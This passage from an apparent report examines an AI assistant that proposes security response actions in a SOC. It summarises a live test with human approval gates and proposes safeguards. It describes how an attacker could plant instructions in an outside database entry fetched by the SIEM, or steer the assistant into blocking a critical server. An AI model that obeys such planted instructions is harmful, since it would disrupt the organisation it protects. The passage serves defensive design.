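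In a live test, Koutidis and colleagues fed the system 54 alerts from three staged attacks, and the assistant proposed 41 actions. Thirty-six were correct proposals to block the attacker's address after repeated password guessing. One proposed killing a process but named the wrong target, which the format check would reject. In the third attack, someone misused a valid account, and the assistant proposed blocking an address four times but never proposed disabling the account. None of the actions ran, because the team required approval for every one. The test therefore shows that requiring approval prevented the mistakes from taking effect, but it gives less evidence about how the system would behave without approval.

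A fixed list limits the kinds of damage, but an attacker might still get the assistant to choose a harmful action from it. The payroll server's address, for example, has the same format as an attacker's, so it would pass the check. The company should add a list of machines and accounts that the assistant may never act on. It should also remove file deletion from the six actions, because deletion can destroy evidence and is hard to undo. The six actions also don't cover some of the steps in the purchasing incident, such as removing one tool or correcting an agent's memory.

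*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a related design from an overlapping team and describes another way to manipulate the assistant. A SIEM often looks up suspicious addresses in outside databases, so an attacker could plant instructions in a database entry and wait for an alert to trigger the lookup. In this design, the SIEM strips known attack patterns and overlong text as records arrive, before the model-based filter reads them. It sends blocked attempts back to the analysts as alerts, so they can see that someone is trying to manipulate the assistant.
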